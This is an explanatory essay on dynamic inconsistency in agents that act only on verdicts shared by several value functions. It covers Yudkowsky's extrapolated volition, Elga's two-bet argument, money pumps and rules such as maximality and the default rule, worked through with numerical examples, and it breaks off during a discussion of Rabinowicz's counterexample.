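# Dynamic inconsistency in agents that act only on verdicts shared by a set of value functions

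## What does it mean to act only on verdicts that several value functions share?

In standard theories of rational choice, an agent has one value function, which assigns a number to every outcome, and should choose whatever scores highest. An agent could instead have several value functions and treat a comparison between two options as settled only when all of them agree. Decision theorists describe such agents as having incomplete preferences. Some writers on artificial intelligence have proposed building similar agents, so that a powerful system could serve human values that nobody can yet state exactly. However, even if all the value functions agree on each choice in a series, the agent may end up with an outcome that every one of them ranks below another it could have had.

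### Where the several functions come from

People's present wishes are a poor guide for a powerful helper, because people get facts wrong and want things they would disown on reflection. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he mistakenly believes the diamond is in it, when it is in box B. Giving Fred box A would fulfil his request but would not get him the diamond. Yudkowsky proposed that an advanced AI should be guided instead by what humanity would wish if people knew more, thought faster and had grown closer to the people they wished to be.

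An idealization procedure is any specified way of improving someone's values, such as adding information or time to reflect. In Fred's case, every sensible procedure gives the same answer. On larger questions, procedures may give different answers, since a person who meets the same books and experiences in a different order may settle on different values. Some philosophers also hold that what is good for a person is just what an idealized version of that person would want. If so, no further fact shows which procedure is right, and choosing one is arbitrary. Acting only where the results agree avoids this choice.

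Yudkowsky's essay contains an early version of this idea. Where the extrapolation scatters, the AI should leave options open and wait for people to decide. It should be "conservative about saying 'yes'", and if the scatter is too great, it should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess. In a remark quoted on LessWrong's page *coherent extrapolated volition*, Yudkowsky wrote that the AI "should only act on the coherent parts". Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives an example in which nearly everyone's idealized self wants not to die at the hands of a rogue AI, but the idealized selves disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should prevent the deaths and leave the choice of toppings alone.

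The 2004 proposal treats coherence as a matter of degree and does not require unanimity, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused preference held by 60%. It also concerns agreement between people more than agreement between several idealizations of one person. A strict test of agreement among value functions simplifies this proposal but is precise enough to reason about.

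Later work has kept some of the motivation but questioned the goal. *Positive Alignment* (2026) does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to a coherent endpoint, and *Position* (2026) objects that Yudkowsky's target requires solving the whole extrapolation problem. A separate argument for allowing incomplete preferences starts from how developers train language models. They often ask people to pick the better of two answers. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that a person forced to pick between answers she cannot compare may pick one today and the other tomorrow. The machine then treats this inconsistency as irrationality. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon conclude that an AI assistant must allow for incomplete human preferences.

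### Shared verdicts and preferential gaps

In *Pick the sugar*, Seamus Bradley imagines a traveller choosing between a scuba holiday and a safari, whose pleasures she finds impossible to compare. Suppose that this is because two idealizations of her, with value functions v1 and v2, disagree. If we write each outcome as a pair of values, with v1 first, we can let scuba be (9, 1) and safari (1, 9).

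Adding $50 of spending money to an option raises its score by one point on either function. Scuba with the money scores (10, 2), so both functions rank it above plain scuba, which scores (9, 1). This is a shared verdict, meaning a comparison of two options on which every value function in the set agrees. The ranking must be strict, so a tie on one function blocks the verdict.

The value functions share no verdict on scuba versus the safari. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls this relation a preferential gap and distinguishes it from indifference. If the traveller were indifferent, adding $50 to one option would make the traveller prefer it, but a preferential gap can persist despite the addition. Scuba with the money is (10, 2) against the safari's (1, 9), so v2 still ranks the safari higher. The money would have to add more than eight points before both functions favoured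 scuba. Gaps can also persist after small losses. Gustafsson calls a slightly worse version of an outcome a souring and marks it with a minus sign, so A− is a soured A.

The same construction appears in the theory of decision aids, where an analyst has only partial information about a client. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) describes methods that collect every model consistent with what the client has said and call one option "necessarily preferred" when all the models agree. Where the models disagree, the analyst may be able to settle the matter by asking the client more questions, but there may be no further questions to ask when the disagreement comes from two idealization procedures that give different results.

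### Three rules behind one slogan

The instruction to act only on shared verdicts can be read in several ways. Read literally, it might tell the agent to choose only an option that every function ranks at least as high as every other available option. Richard Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, calls this rule optimality and shows that it permits neither option when the only two available are incomparable. An agent that has to choose needs a weaker rule, and there are at least three candidates.

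Maximality permits an option unless there is an alternative that every value function ranks above it. The default rule starts from a fixed default, such as doing nothing, and lets the agent leave it only for an option that every value function ranks higher. E-admissibility, a term from the philosopher Isaac Levi, permits an option only if at least one value function ranks it best.

We can see how much these differ by giving the traveller three more options. She can stay at home, which is the default, go to a lake that neither function ranks first, or go to the same lake and take a slightly worse room at the hotel.

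| Option | (v1, v2) | Maximality | Default rule | E-admissibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home (default) | (2, 2) | no | yes | no |
| Scuba | (9, 1) | yes | no | yes |
| Safari | (1, 9) | yes | no | yes |
| Lake | (4, 4) | yes | yes | no |
| Lake− (worse room) | (3, 3) | no | yes | no |

Under maximality, shared verdicts only rule options out. Both functions rank the lake above home and the worse room, so those two are ruled out. The traveller may take any of the other three options, including a scuba trip that v2 ranks last. Richard Bradley prefers a stricter rule, strong maximality, for agents whose preferences are not transitive. Shared preferences are transitive, because if every function ranks X above Y and Y above Z, then every function ranks X above Z. Bradley proves that the two rules permit the same options when preferences are transitive, so the stricter rule makes no difference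 here.

E-admissibility is narrower than maximality, because if some function ranks an option first, the functions cannot all rank an alternative higher. It rules out compromise options that maximality allows. Seamus Bradley objects that an option that is second best on every ranking may still be a sensible choice, and he wants a theory of choice to allow it.

The default rule permits the lake and forbids both of the options that E-admissibility allows. On its own, it also lets the traveller stay at home or take the worse room, so a careful designer would add maximality as a second test, which leaves only the lake. This rule is the closest of the three to Yudkowsky's caution about saying yes. But its result depends heavily on the default, so an arbitrary starting point can replace the arbitrary choice between value functions. If the traveller had already booked the scuba trip, making it the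 default, no option would beat its 9 on v1, and she would have to go diving however badly v2 rated it.

### Trees and plans

So far the traveller has made one choice. Decision theorists represent a series of choices with a decision tree, a diagram with a node for each point at which the agent chooses, a branch for each option at that point, and an outcome at the end of every path. Some trees also have nodes at which chance determines which branch follows. Gustafsson defines a plan as specifying what to choose at every choice node that the agent could reach while following it, so a plan need not cover nodes that it rules out.

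Seamus Bradley's "holiday puzzle", which he takes from the philosopher Brian Hedden, is a tree with two steps. One box holds the scuba tickets and another holds the safari tickets. On Monday the traveller puts $50 into one of the boxes, and on Tuesday she takes one of them home. She knows all this in advance. Four plans are open to her on Monday:

| Monday: $50 goes with | Tuesday: she takes | Outcome |
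|---|---|---|
| Scuba | Scuba | (10, 2) |
| Scuba | Safari | (1, 9) |
| Safari | Safari | (2, 10) |
| Safari | Scuba | (9, 1) |

The last plan gives her scuba without the $50, whereas the first would have given her scuba with it. But if the $50 is in the safari box on Tuesday, she chooses between safari with the money, valued at (2, 10), and scuba without it, valued at (9, 1). This is a gap, because v1 ranks scuba first and v2 ranks safari first. Maximality and E-admissibility therefore both permit either box.

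### Three ways a plan can lack endorsement

The most serious way for a plan to fall short of full support is to be dominated, meaning that every value function ranks it below the same available alternative. Putting the money with the safari and then going diving is a dominated plan.

A plan may also be no value function's first choice. Each function then ranks some other plan above it, though not necessarily the same one.

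A plan can also fail in a way that falls between these, by not being best under any weighting. A weighting is a set of non-negative weights, not all zero, used to add several value functions into one. However much the agent cares about v1 relative to v2, some other plan scores higher. The scales on which the functions measure value do not matter here, since rescaling a function changes only which weights make a given plan best.

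Three plans have outcomes (9, 1), (1, 9) and (c, c), where the number c can vary. If v1 gets a share w of the weight and v2 gets the rest, the first plan scores 1 + 8w, the second 9 − 8w, and the third c. The better of the first two plans scores at least 5, whatever w is.

- If c is below 1, both functions rank the third plan below the first, so it is dominated.
- If c is between 1 and 5, nothing dominates it, but it is best under no weighting.
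- If c is between 5 and 9, it is best when the functions count equally, though it is neither function's first choice.
- Above 9, both functions rank it first.

A dominated plan is not best under any weighting, because a rival that scores higher on every function also scores higher on any weighted sum. A plan that is not best under any weighting is not any function's first choice, because putting all the weight on a single function is itself a weighting. The cases with c between 1 and 9 show that the converse of each implication is false. The first implication requires the rival to score strictly higher on every function. For example, (5, 5) scores lower than (5, 6) on v2 but the same on v1, so it ties for best when v1 gets all the weight.

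Only domination is clearly a fault by the agent's own standards, because all its value functions then favour the same replacement. Being no value function's first choice may be no fault at all, as the lake example shows. The middle case is harder to judge, and it matters for whether consistency over time pushes an agent back towards a single weighting.

### Two kinds of failure over time

In the strict sense, an agent is dynamically inconsistent if it judges a plan best at the start and later abandons it, although nothing unforeseen has happened. A single value function that changes over time is enough to produce this. On Sunday night, someone may prefer a six o'clock run to a lie-in and set an alarm, then wake up with the opposite preference and stay in bed. The plan they end up following need not be dominated, because if we treat the evening and morning rankings as two value functions,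 the lie-in comes first in the morning ranking.

An agent can also fail in a different way, by ending up with a dominated plan, even if it never abandons a plan. In the philosopher Adam Elga's example of two bets offered one after the other, this can happen to an agent that never made a plan and simply turned down each bet as it came. The discussion below covers both failures, partly because a remedy for one may do little for the other. For example, resolute choice means carrying out a plan adopted earlier even where one would otherwise choose differently, so it doesn't help an agent that adopted no plan.

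In the holiday puzzle, the traveller can both drop her plan and finish with a dominated one. Suppose that on Monday she settles on the safari with the money, one of her two undominated plans, and on Tuesday she takes the scuba box. Seamus Bradley calls this "dynamically incoherent", because on Tuesday she does something she would not endorse given her Monday preferences. Unlike the runner, she has not changed her values. On Monday she could reject scuba without the money because scuba with the money was still available. By Tuesday it is not, and v1 and v2 have always disagreed about the two options that remain.

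## How can refusing every disputed option produce an outcome that all the value functions rank lower?

The traveller in the holiday puzzle reached a dominated plan by adding $50 to one holiday and then taking the other. An agent can also reach one just by refusing every option its value functions disagree about. The best-known example comes from a debate about belief, in which Elga's *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010) used it to argue that a perfectly rational person would have exact probabilities.

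### Elga's two bets

Some evidence seems too thin to support an exact probability. Elga imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and asks how likely it is that the next object will also be toothpaste. Several philosophers think that any single number, such as 54%, would be a mistake, and that a reasonable person would have a range of probabilities, perhaps everything from 10% to 80%. More computing power would not narrow the range, because the evidence does not single out a number. Someone who has two idealization procedures and no further fact to show which is right is in a similar position.

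Elga's argument against such ranges uses two bets on a proposition H, for example that it will rain tomorrow.

| | If H is true | If H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 |
| Both bets | win $5 | win $5 |
| Neither bet | $0 | $0 |

Someone offers you bet A and, as soon as you answer, bet B. You know from the start that both offers are coming. Your opinion about H stays the same throughout, you care only about money, and each extra dollar matters to you as much as the last. The advance notice is essential because, without it, turning down A would just be turning down a gamble, and by the time B arrived you could no longer get the sure gain.

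A person who assigns H an exact probability x and goes by expected value will take at least one of these bets. *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour* (Mahtani 2016) gives the calculation. The expected value of A is −10x + 15(1 − x), or 15 − 25x, which is positive whenever x is below 60%. The expected value of B is 25x − 10, which is positive whenever x is above 40%. Every probability is below 60% or above 40%, so at least one bet always has positive expected value. She may take only one. If she puts the chance of rain at 10%, for example, A is worth $12.50 to her and B is worth −$7.50, so she takes A and refuses B.

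Now suppose that her probability for rain is the whole range from 10% to 80%. Across that range, the expected value of A falls from $12.50 to −$5, and that of B rises from −$7.50 to $10. Each bet has a positive expected value at some probabilities in the range and a negative one at others. It is natural to say that she may take or refuse either bet, and both maximality and E-admissibility permit this. But then she may refuse both and get nothing, when taking both would have given her $5 whether or not it rained.

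Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational agent in this situation accepts at least one of the bets. Refusing both is worse than accepting both whether or not it rains, and the agent can see this in advance. Elga concludes that any rule that allows the agent to refuse both is too permissive. In the rest of the paper, he argues against repairing such rules by judging whole sequences of choices, holding the agent to a plan, narrowing its range of probabilities as it acts, or having it bet using the midpoint of that range.

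Philosophers disagree about whether refusing both bets is irrational. Elga holds that it is, but admits to having no further argument and invites the reader to picture someone refusing both. Mahtani agrees with him and thinks no argument is required. Isaac Levi knew that his theory could permit both refusals and accepted the consequence. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue against Elga that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), they defend rules that permit refusing both bets without requiring it. The encyclopedia entry also mentions a very similar example that Peter Hammond published in 1988, and argues that ranges of probabilities could be a sound way to describe belief even if no good decision rule existed.

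Much of this dispute is about whether the person who refuses both bets is irrational or has faulty beliefs. Someone choosing a decision rule for an agent can leave that question open, because an agent that refuses both bets ends up $5 worse off in every case than it could have been, by a standard it fully accepts.

### Two projects and two value functions

We can turn the bets into a problem about values by replacing the two possible states of the weather with two value functions. Suppose that two ways of idealizing a landowner's values produce different functions, v1, which gives more weight to wild land, and v2, which gives more weight to housing. Project A would build homes on a meadow. Project B would pull down a few old houses by the river and let the land return to marsh. The effects of both projects are certain.

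| Plan | (v1, v2) |
|---|---|
| Project A only | (−10, 15) |
| Project B only | (15, −10) |
| Both projects | (5, 5) |
| Neither project | (0, 0) |

An agent acting for the landowner follows the default rule, and its default at each choice is to do nothing. It first declines project A because v1 ranks it below doing nothing, so the two functions don't share a verdict in its favour. It then declines project B because v2 ranks that project below doing nothing. The agent ends at (0, 0). Doing both projects would have reached (5, 5), which both functions rank higher, so the agent has followed a dominated plan.

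The default rule is worse here than the permissive rules that Elga criticized. Maximality and E-admissibility allow an agent to accept or decline each project, so it reaches the dominated plan only if it declines both. The default rule requires it to decline both, so every agent that follows the rule reaches the dominated plan. *Twofold Conservatism in Choice under Uncertainty* (Echenique, Pomatto and Vinson, 2020) describes much the same rule, with the status quo as the default, as the standard economic model of conservative choice, and credits it to Bewley.

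Other writers have also noticed that problems about imprecise belief and conflicting values have the same structure. Rabinowicz's *From values to probabilities* adapts a model of incomparable values to probabilities. Bradley and Steele point out that if Elga's argument worked, a version of it would show that no goods are incommensurable, which is too strong a conclusion according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. That may be a reason to doubt Elga's conclusion about rational belief, but the landowner's agent is still at (0, 0).

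The two cases differ in one way. By tomorrow night, a person who refused both bets will know whether it rained, and so which bet she should have taken. If the choice between idealization procedures is arbitrary, nothing that happens later will show that v1 was right and v2 wrong. But the objection to refusing both options doesn't depend on finding out which was right. The person could see before she knew whether it would rain that she was giving up $5, and the agent can see before either project begins that it is giving up (5, 5).

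### Why a weight acts like a probability

If we give v1 a weight of w and v2 a weight of 1 − w, project A scores −10w + 15(1 − w), or 15 − 25w. Project B scores 25w − 10. These are Mahtani's formulas with w in place of x, so the weight on v1 plays the same role as the probability of H in the bets.

The two scores always add up to 5. Adding B to A improves the total exactly when B's score is positive, which is when w is above 0.4. Adding A to B improves the total exactly when w is below 0.6.

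| Weight on v1 | A only | B only | Both | Neither | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | −5 | 5 | 0 | A only |
| 0.4 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | A only or both |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 0 | Both |
| 0.6 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | B only or both |
| 0.8 | −5 | 10 | 5 | 0 | B only |

Doing neither project is never best, since doing both scores 5 at every weight. An agent with a fixed weight, even an arbitrary one, would take on at least one project. Declining A makes sense only if w is at least 0.6, and declining B makes sense only if w is at most 0.4, so an agent that declines both acts as though its weight changed between the two choices.

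The match arises because an expected value multiplies each payoff by its probability, just as a weighted sum of value functions multiplies each value by its weight. In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, Nau (2006) compares agents with one utility function and many probability distributions to agents with one distribution and many utility functions, and finds that the roles are "merely reversed". Nau also observes that having utilities on a larger scale in some states of the world than in others would affect a person's choices in the same way as a difference in belief. For example, someone to whom money matters twice as much on wet days will bet on rain as though she thought it more likely.

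The same problem arises when the value functions disagree less. The pair v1 and v2 corresponds to the widest possible range of probabilities, from 0 to 1, because whatever both functions agree on holds at every weight in between. Elga's narrower range corresponds to two less extreme value functions, one giving v1 a weight of 0.1 and the other a weight of 0.8. On these, project A is worth (12.5, −5) and project B is worth (−7.5, 10), so the agent still declines each one, even though both together are still worth (5, 5).

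With weights of 0.45 and 0.55, however, project A is worth (3.75, 1.25) and project B (1.25, 3.75), so both functions favour both projects and the agent goes ahead. Mild disagreement can still cause the problem with other projects. Elga notes that for anyone with an imprecise probability for some proposition, some pair of bets will produce it. If we change the projects to (−10, 10.5) and (10.5, −10), the functions with weights of 0.45 and 0.55 disagree about each one, so the agent refuses both, although together they would gain half a point according to each function. As the functions come closer together, the gain the agent can miss in this way shrinks relative to the stakes of the individual projects.

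### Declining a project is a disputed choice too

Declining project A is as disputed as accepting it, since v2 ranks declining 15 points lower than accepting. An agent that follows the default rule therefore acts without a shared verdict even when it declines, and it declines only because the rule treats that answer as the default. Over the two choices, it follows v1's ranking once and v2's ranking once. On each function, it avoids a loss of 10 and misses a gain of 15.

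Optimality, which requires actual agreement even for declining, would permit neither accepting nor declining either project. Roberts, in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, rejects the corresponding rule for probabilities as too demanding and prefers to treat imprecise probabilities as vague ones. On this account, someone who refuses both of Elga's bets has definitely made at least one mistake, though it may be indeterminate which refusal it was. The table of weights shows the same for the projects: declining A was the mistake below 0.4, declining B was the mistake above 0.6, and both were mistakes in between. At least one refusal is therefore a mistake on every weighting, but it is a different refusal for each of the two value functions taken alone.

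The functions also disagree about what the agent should have done instead. On v1 the best plan is B alone, which scores 15, and on v2 it is A alone. Doing both comes second on each, and the only relevant shared verdict is that doing both beats doing neither. If the agent chose among the four plans in a single decision, maximality would rule out doing neither and permit the other three. E-admissibility, applied to just v1 and v2, would also rule out doing both. This is why Elga's premise requires the agent to accept at least one bet, but not necessarily both. The agent's own standard is enough to support the criticism that it should not have refused both projects. Anyone who says it should have done both is recommending a compromise, and would have to defend it against people who prefer doing only one.

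### Defaults and packages

So far, neither project happens unless the agent starts it. Now suppose both projects are already under way and will continue unless the agent stops them. Stopping project A would change the outcome from (5, 5) to (15, −10), which v2 ranks lower. Stopping project B would change it to (−10, 15), which v1 ranks lower. The agent therefore leaves both running and gets (5, 5). It now avoids the dominated plan, although only the default has changed.

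There are two other possible starting points, and the agent is stuck at those as well.

| What happens if the agent never intervenes | Outcome under the default rule |
|---|---|
| Neither project runs | (0, 0) |
| Both projects run | (5, 5) |
| Only project A runs | (−10, 15) |
| Only project B runs | (15, −10) |

If only project A is running, v2 ranks that outcome highest, so the two functions never both favour stopping A or adding B. Starting or stopping one project always raises the score on one function and lowers it on the other. The agent never makes such a change, so the default outcome occurs, and anyone who can decide what counts as doing nothing can decide the result. Only the first starting point leads to a dominated plan, but in the last two, one function ranks the default outcome highest and the other ranks it lowest.

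Bundling the projects also changes the answer. If the agent must either do both or do neither, it compares (5, 5) with (0, 0), and both functions favour doing both. Seamus Bradley's *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories* (2018) makes the same comparison for Elga's bets, between a single choice among the four combinations and two choices in a row. Maximin, one of the rules he tries, picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest. An agent using it accepts both bets in the single choice, but refuses each in turn if it does not look ahead. The default rule gives the same pair of results. In a single choice among the four plans, doing both is the only one that v1 and v2 both rank above doing neither, so the agent chooses it over the default.

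Splitting a proposal can also turn approval into rejection. Suppose the landowner's agent is considering a land-use scheme worth (5, 5), with one clause about building on the meadow and another about restoring the marsh. The agent would approve the whole scheme. But if a neighbour who dislikes it persuades the landowner to present the clauses separately, the agent will reject both. How a proposal is divided may depend on who is asking or which request arrives first, and neither is relevant to the values at stake.

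The agent could avoid this by evaluating its options as one package, but only if it notices that the two projects belong together while the first is still available. An agent that sees only the meadow project, valued at (−10, 15), has no obvious reason to look for a marsh project to pair with it.

### What has to add up

The figure of (5, 5) comes from adding each function's score for project A to its score for project B. This assumes that the projects do not interfere with each other. If the new homes drained water from the marsh, doing both projects might be worth (−2, 5), and only the second function would rank that above doing nothing.

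With only two projects, the argument doesn't require adding values. It works with any numbers for which v1 ranks the plans in the order B alone, both, neither, A alone, and v2 ranks them in the order A alone, both, neither, B alone. Elga similarly assumes that each dollar is worth the same only for convenience, and notes that the examples would work on other scales. Addition matters when there are many projects, because it lets us work out the value of a large collection from the values of its members.

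The argument does not require the two functions to share a unit. If we multiply every v2 score by 100, project A becomes (−10, 1500), project B becomes (15, −1000), and doing both becomes (5, 500). The agent still declines each project, and both functions still rank declining both below doing both. Rescaling does change the range of weights on v1 for which doing both is best, here to between about 0.985 and 0.993. Without a common unit, a score of (5, 5) does not mean that the plan is equally good on both functions.

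The argument compares a gain on v1 only with a loss on v1, and does the same on v2. Readers could easily mistake it for a claim that a gain of 15 on v2 outweighs a loss of 10 on v1. That claim would need an exchange rate between the functions, and someone who thinks the two idealizations cannot be compared would be right to reject it.

Lederman's *Of marbles and matchsticks* provides a natural example. Mira loves marbles and matchsticks for very different reasons and has no settled rate at which she would swap one for the other. She prefers neither trading two marbles for four matchsticks nor keeping what she has, and the same is true of trading two matchsticks for four marbles. Lederman uses these trades to build a puzzle about tossing a coin between them, but we can also imagine someone offering Mira one trade and then the other. If she turns down both because neither is clearly an improvement,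 she keeps what she has. Accepting both would have left her with two more marbles and two more matchsticks, which she would certainly prefer, whatever a marble is worth to her in matchsticks.

### A hundred projects

The missed gain of 5 grows when such choices are repeated. Suppose the agent faces 100 projects one at a time, 50 like A and 50 like B. Doing all of them brings 50 gains of 15 and 50 losses of 10 on each function, for a total of 250. Under the default rule, the agent declines every project and gets nothing. It also has no chance to correct itself along the way. Because the values add up, each new project gains 15 on one function and loses 10 on the other regardless of what came before, so the hundredth project is as disputed as the first.

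Maximality permits the agent to accept or decline each project. If it accepts a projects of the first kind and b of the second, the outcome is (15b − 10a, 15a − 10b). One more project of each kind would add 5 on both functions, so any plan that leaves out at least one of each kind is dominated. The agent can avoid domination only by accepting all 50 projects of at least one kind. An agent that decided each case by tossing a fair coin would avoid domination about once in 560 trillion attempts. With two projects, only one of the four permitted plans is dominated, but with 100, an agent that makes its permitted choices without coordinating them is practically certain to end up with a dominated plan.

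The coin-tossing agent would still do better on average than the cautious one, which follows the default rule and scores 0. It would typically accept about 25 projects of each kind and score around 125 on both functions, half of what was available. However, in roughly 2% of attempts an uneven run of acceptances would leave v1 below zero, which cannot happen under the default rule, and v2 would fall below zero equally often.

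Adding value functions makes unanimity harder to reach and can make the losses larger. Suppose there are ten value functions and ten projects, and each project lowers a different function by 10 and raises each of the other nine by 15. Under the default rule, the agent declines all ten projects, although doing them all would raise every function by 125. If only nine of the ten functions had to agree, the agent would accept every project. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, which treated coherence as a matter of degree, is compatible with such a rule. The rule would not help when there are only two functions and they disagree.

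The default rule still has the advantage that an agent following it never moves to an outcome that any of its value functions ranks below the default, even if it doesn't know which projects will come next. Doing all 100 projects ends above the default on both functions, but either one may fall below it along the way. If projects of the two kinds alternate, neither function ever falls more than 10 points below zero. If all 50 projects like A come first, v1 falls to −500 before the projects like B bring it back up to 250. An agent that accepts the projects like A is relying on the projects like B to arrive, and on itself to accept them even though v2 ranks each one below doing nothing.

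## Can a series of choices be wrong when no single choice in it was?

The agent that declined both land projects missed a gain. An agent that accepts disputed trades can also lose something it already has. Maximality permits such losses, but the default rule usually prevents them. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent that loses in this way has made a mistake, because each of its choices looks acceptable on its own.

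### Two disputed trades that add up to a loss

Suppose an agent holds A, worth (10, 10), and can trade it for B, worth (15, 0). If it takes B, it can trade B for A−, a slightly worse, or "soured", version of A worth (9, 9). It knows about both offers from the start. Gustafsson calls this decision tree the Single-Souring Money Pump and credits it to the philosopher Ruth Chang. A money pump is a series of trades that leaves an agent paying for something it could have kept for free.

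| Trade | Change on v1 | Change on v2 |
|---|---|---|
| A for B | +5 | −10 |
| B for A− | −6 | +9 |
| Both trades | −1 | −1 |

The functions share no verdict on A versus B, so maximality permits the agent to trade A for B. They share no verdict on B versus A− either, so it may then trade B for A−, which both functions rank below A. E-admissibility permits the same two trades, because v1 ranks B above A and v2 ranks A− above B. An agent that applies either rule to one choice at a time never compares A− with A, because it has given up A by the time it can have A−.

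An agent with a fixed weighting would not make both trades. If v1 has weight w and v2 has weight 1 − w, A scores 10, A− scores 9 and B scores 15w. Trading A for B raises the score only if w is above two thirds, and trading B for A− raises it only if w is below 0.6. So on every weighting at least one trade lowers the score, but neither trade lowers it on every weighting. Roberts's view of the two refused bets would apply here too, so it may be indeterminate which trade was the mistake.

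The loss can be much larger than one point. The agent may also trade B for an outcome worth (1, 1), since v2 ranks that outcome above B, so two trades could take the agent from (10, 10) to (1, 1). A trading partner could also bring the agent to (1, 1) one point at a time, by offering B again after each small loss.

In this tree, the agent can avoid the dominated plan by keeping A. The Dual-Souring Money Pump, which Gustafsson traces to Peter Hammond, removes that option. The agent first chooses between A and B, and can then swap A for B−, worth (14, −1), or B for A−. The value functions rank the options differently at each choice. Two of the four plans are dominated, and each first choice leaves one of them open. The holiday puzzle has the same structure, since the traveller could add the $50 to either holiday and then still take the other. An agent that tossed a fair coin at each choice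 would follow a dominated plan half the time in the dual-souring tree and a quarter of the time in the single-souring tree.

### Why the default rule avoids this loss

Now suppose that the agent follows the default rule, and that its default at every offer is to keep what it has. It trades only if every value function ranks the new holding above the old one. If its holdings are X₀, X₁ and so on up to Xₙ, then for every function v in the set,

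v(X₀) < v(X₁) < … < v(Xₙ).

The agent trades only when every value function ranks the new holding above the old one, so after any series of trades, every function ranks the final holding above the first. If the agent never trades, it still has what it started with. The proof works for any number of functions and trades. In the single-souring tree, the agent keeps A because v2 ranks B below A.

The proof assumes that the set of functions stays fixed. If the set changed between trades, the inequalities would no longer form a chain. The proof also depends on the default, because doing nothing does not always mean keeping what one has. Suppose that the agent's A will turn into B at the end of the month unless it acts, and that B will turn into A− a month later unless it acts. The agent does not act to keep A, because v1 does not rank A above B. A month later it does not act to keep B, because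 v2 does not rank B above A−, so it ends up with A−. With these defaults, the rule requires the same loss that it prevented when doing nothing meant keeping what one had.

The agreement must also be unanimous. Under the rule that nine of ten value functions are enough, an agent can accept ten trades that together leave it worse off on every function. Each trade lowers a different function by 10 and raises the other nine by 1, so the agent accepts all ten. Each function has then gained 9 points and lost 10. Gustafsson describes a related problem with majority rule, which can produce a cycle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The best-known money pumps exploit preferences of that kind.

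The default rule that stops an agent from moving from A to A− also stops it from moving from A− to A. Suppose the single-souring trades run in reverse, so that the agent starts with A− and can trade it for B, and then B for A. Trading A− for B would lower its score on v2 by 9 points, so the agent declines and stays at (9, 9). Making both trades would have brought it to (10, 10).

Gustafsson finds handing an exploiter a free lunch worrying "in a separate way" from merely making choices that lead to a worse result than some alternative would have. He argues that the second failure isn't enough to show irrationality, because even clearly rational preferences can lead to it when the series of trades is infinite. An agent that stays at A− has not handed anyone a free lunch. But v1 and v2 rank outcomes, so both put A− one point below A regardless of how the agent came to have it or who profited.

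There is a better reason to treat the failures differently. If an agent follows the default rule and its default is to keep what it has, it can only miss gains. An agent that follows maximality could, given suitable offers, keep making permitted trades until both functions ranked its position far below where it began.

### Permitted losses and required losses

Gustafsson calls a money pump "forcing" if rationality requires the agent to go along at every step. A pump is non-forcing if going along is never irrational but at some step is not required either. For an agent that follows maximality, the single-souring pump is non-forcing, since the agent may keep A, or take B and stop. If it stops at B, the exploiter has swapped one good for another and may have gained nothing. Gustafsson therefore thinks non-forcing pumps are implausible as exploitation schemes, and he builds a more complicated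 forcing one, the Precaution Money Pump, for agents that look ahead. The ten trades under the nine-out-of-ten rule are also forcing if the agent considers each offer separately, because the rule requires it to accept every one.

A designer worried about accidents has less reason to be reassured, because an agent can end up with A− even when no exploiter plans it or profits from it. Suppose an agent faces 20 separate single-souring trees and tosses a coin whenever its value functions disagree. It has a three in four chance of avoiding A− in each tree, but only about a 0.3% chance of avoiding it in all 20.

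### Sally and the second bet

One natural response is that the agent's trades were acceptable individually but not as a series. Elga calls this idea "Sequence" and adapts it from proposals by Caspar Hare and Brian Weatherson. It is attractive in the case of the two bets because someone with imprecise probabilities could still take or leave bet B when it came alone, but refusing both A and B would be irrational.

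Elga rejects Sequence by comparing two situations. Sally cares only about money and has a very wide range of probabilities for rain. In one situation, she has just refused bet A and now has to decide about bet B. In the other, she is offered only bet B. The financial consequences of taking B are the same in both situations, as are those of refusing it, and so is her opinion about the weather. Elga concludes that rationality must require the same of her in both. According to Sequence, however, she can rationally refuse B if it is the only bet, but not if she has already refused A.

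A defender of Sequence could reply that refusing B is permissible in both situations. The assessment of everything Sally has done differs, unsurprisingly, because in one situation she has also refused another bet. This reply is consistent, but it leaves Sally with a practical problem. If she has refused A and wants to be perfectly rational, she has to accept B. The requirement on the series has then become a requirement on her present choice, based on a bet she can no longer take. If she doesn't have to accept B, it is unclear what the requirement on the series requires her to do.

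Gustafsson turns this difficulty into a general principle, the Principle of Rational Decomposition. It says that if an agent whose beliefs and preferences are not themselves irrational makes an irrational series of choices, at least one of those choices must have been irrational. He argues that agents make each choice at a particular time, so a ban on a series can guide them only by ruling something out at a particular moment, most plausibly when they are about to complete the series. If the ban rules out the final choice, then that choice was irrational, as the principle requires. If it doesn't, the agent did nothing wrong at any moment.

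Familiar cases in which two acts are fine separately but bad together don't refute the principle. Suppose either of two medicines would cure a patient but taking both would be dangerous. Once the patient has taken one, taking the other is plainly a mistake. Gustafsson makes the general point that such examples are unconvincing when the choices come one after the other. The money pump is a harder case because the last choice does not become plainly wrong. When the agent holds B, v2 still ranks A− above it.

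Rabinowicz offered a counterexample in which an agent is undecided between two rankings, the same ones that v1 and v2 give. One puts B first, then A, then A−, and the other puts A first, then A−, then B. Rabinowicz argued that neither trade is prohibited, because each is an improvement according to one of the rankings, but that making both is prohibited, because both rankings put A above A−.

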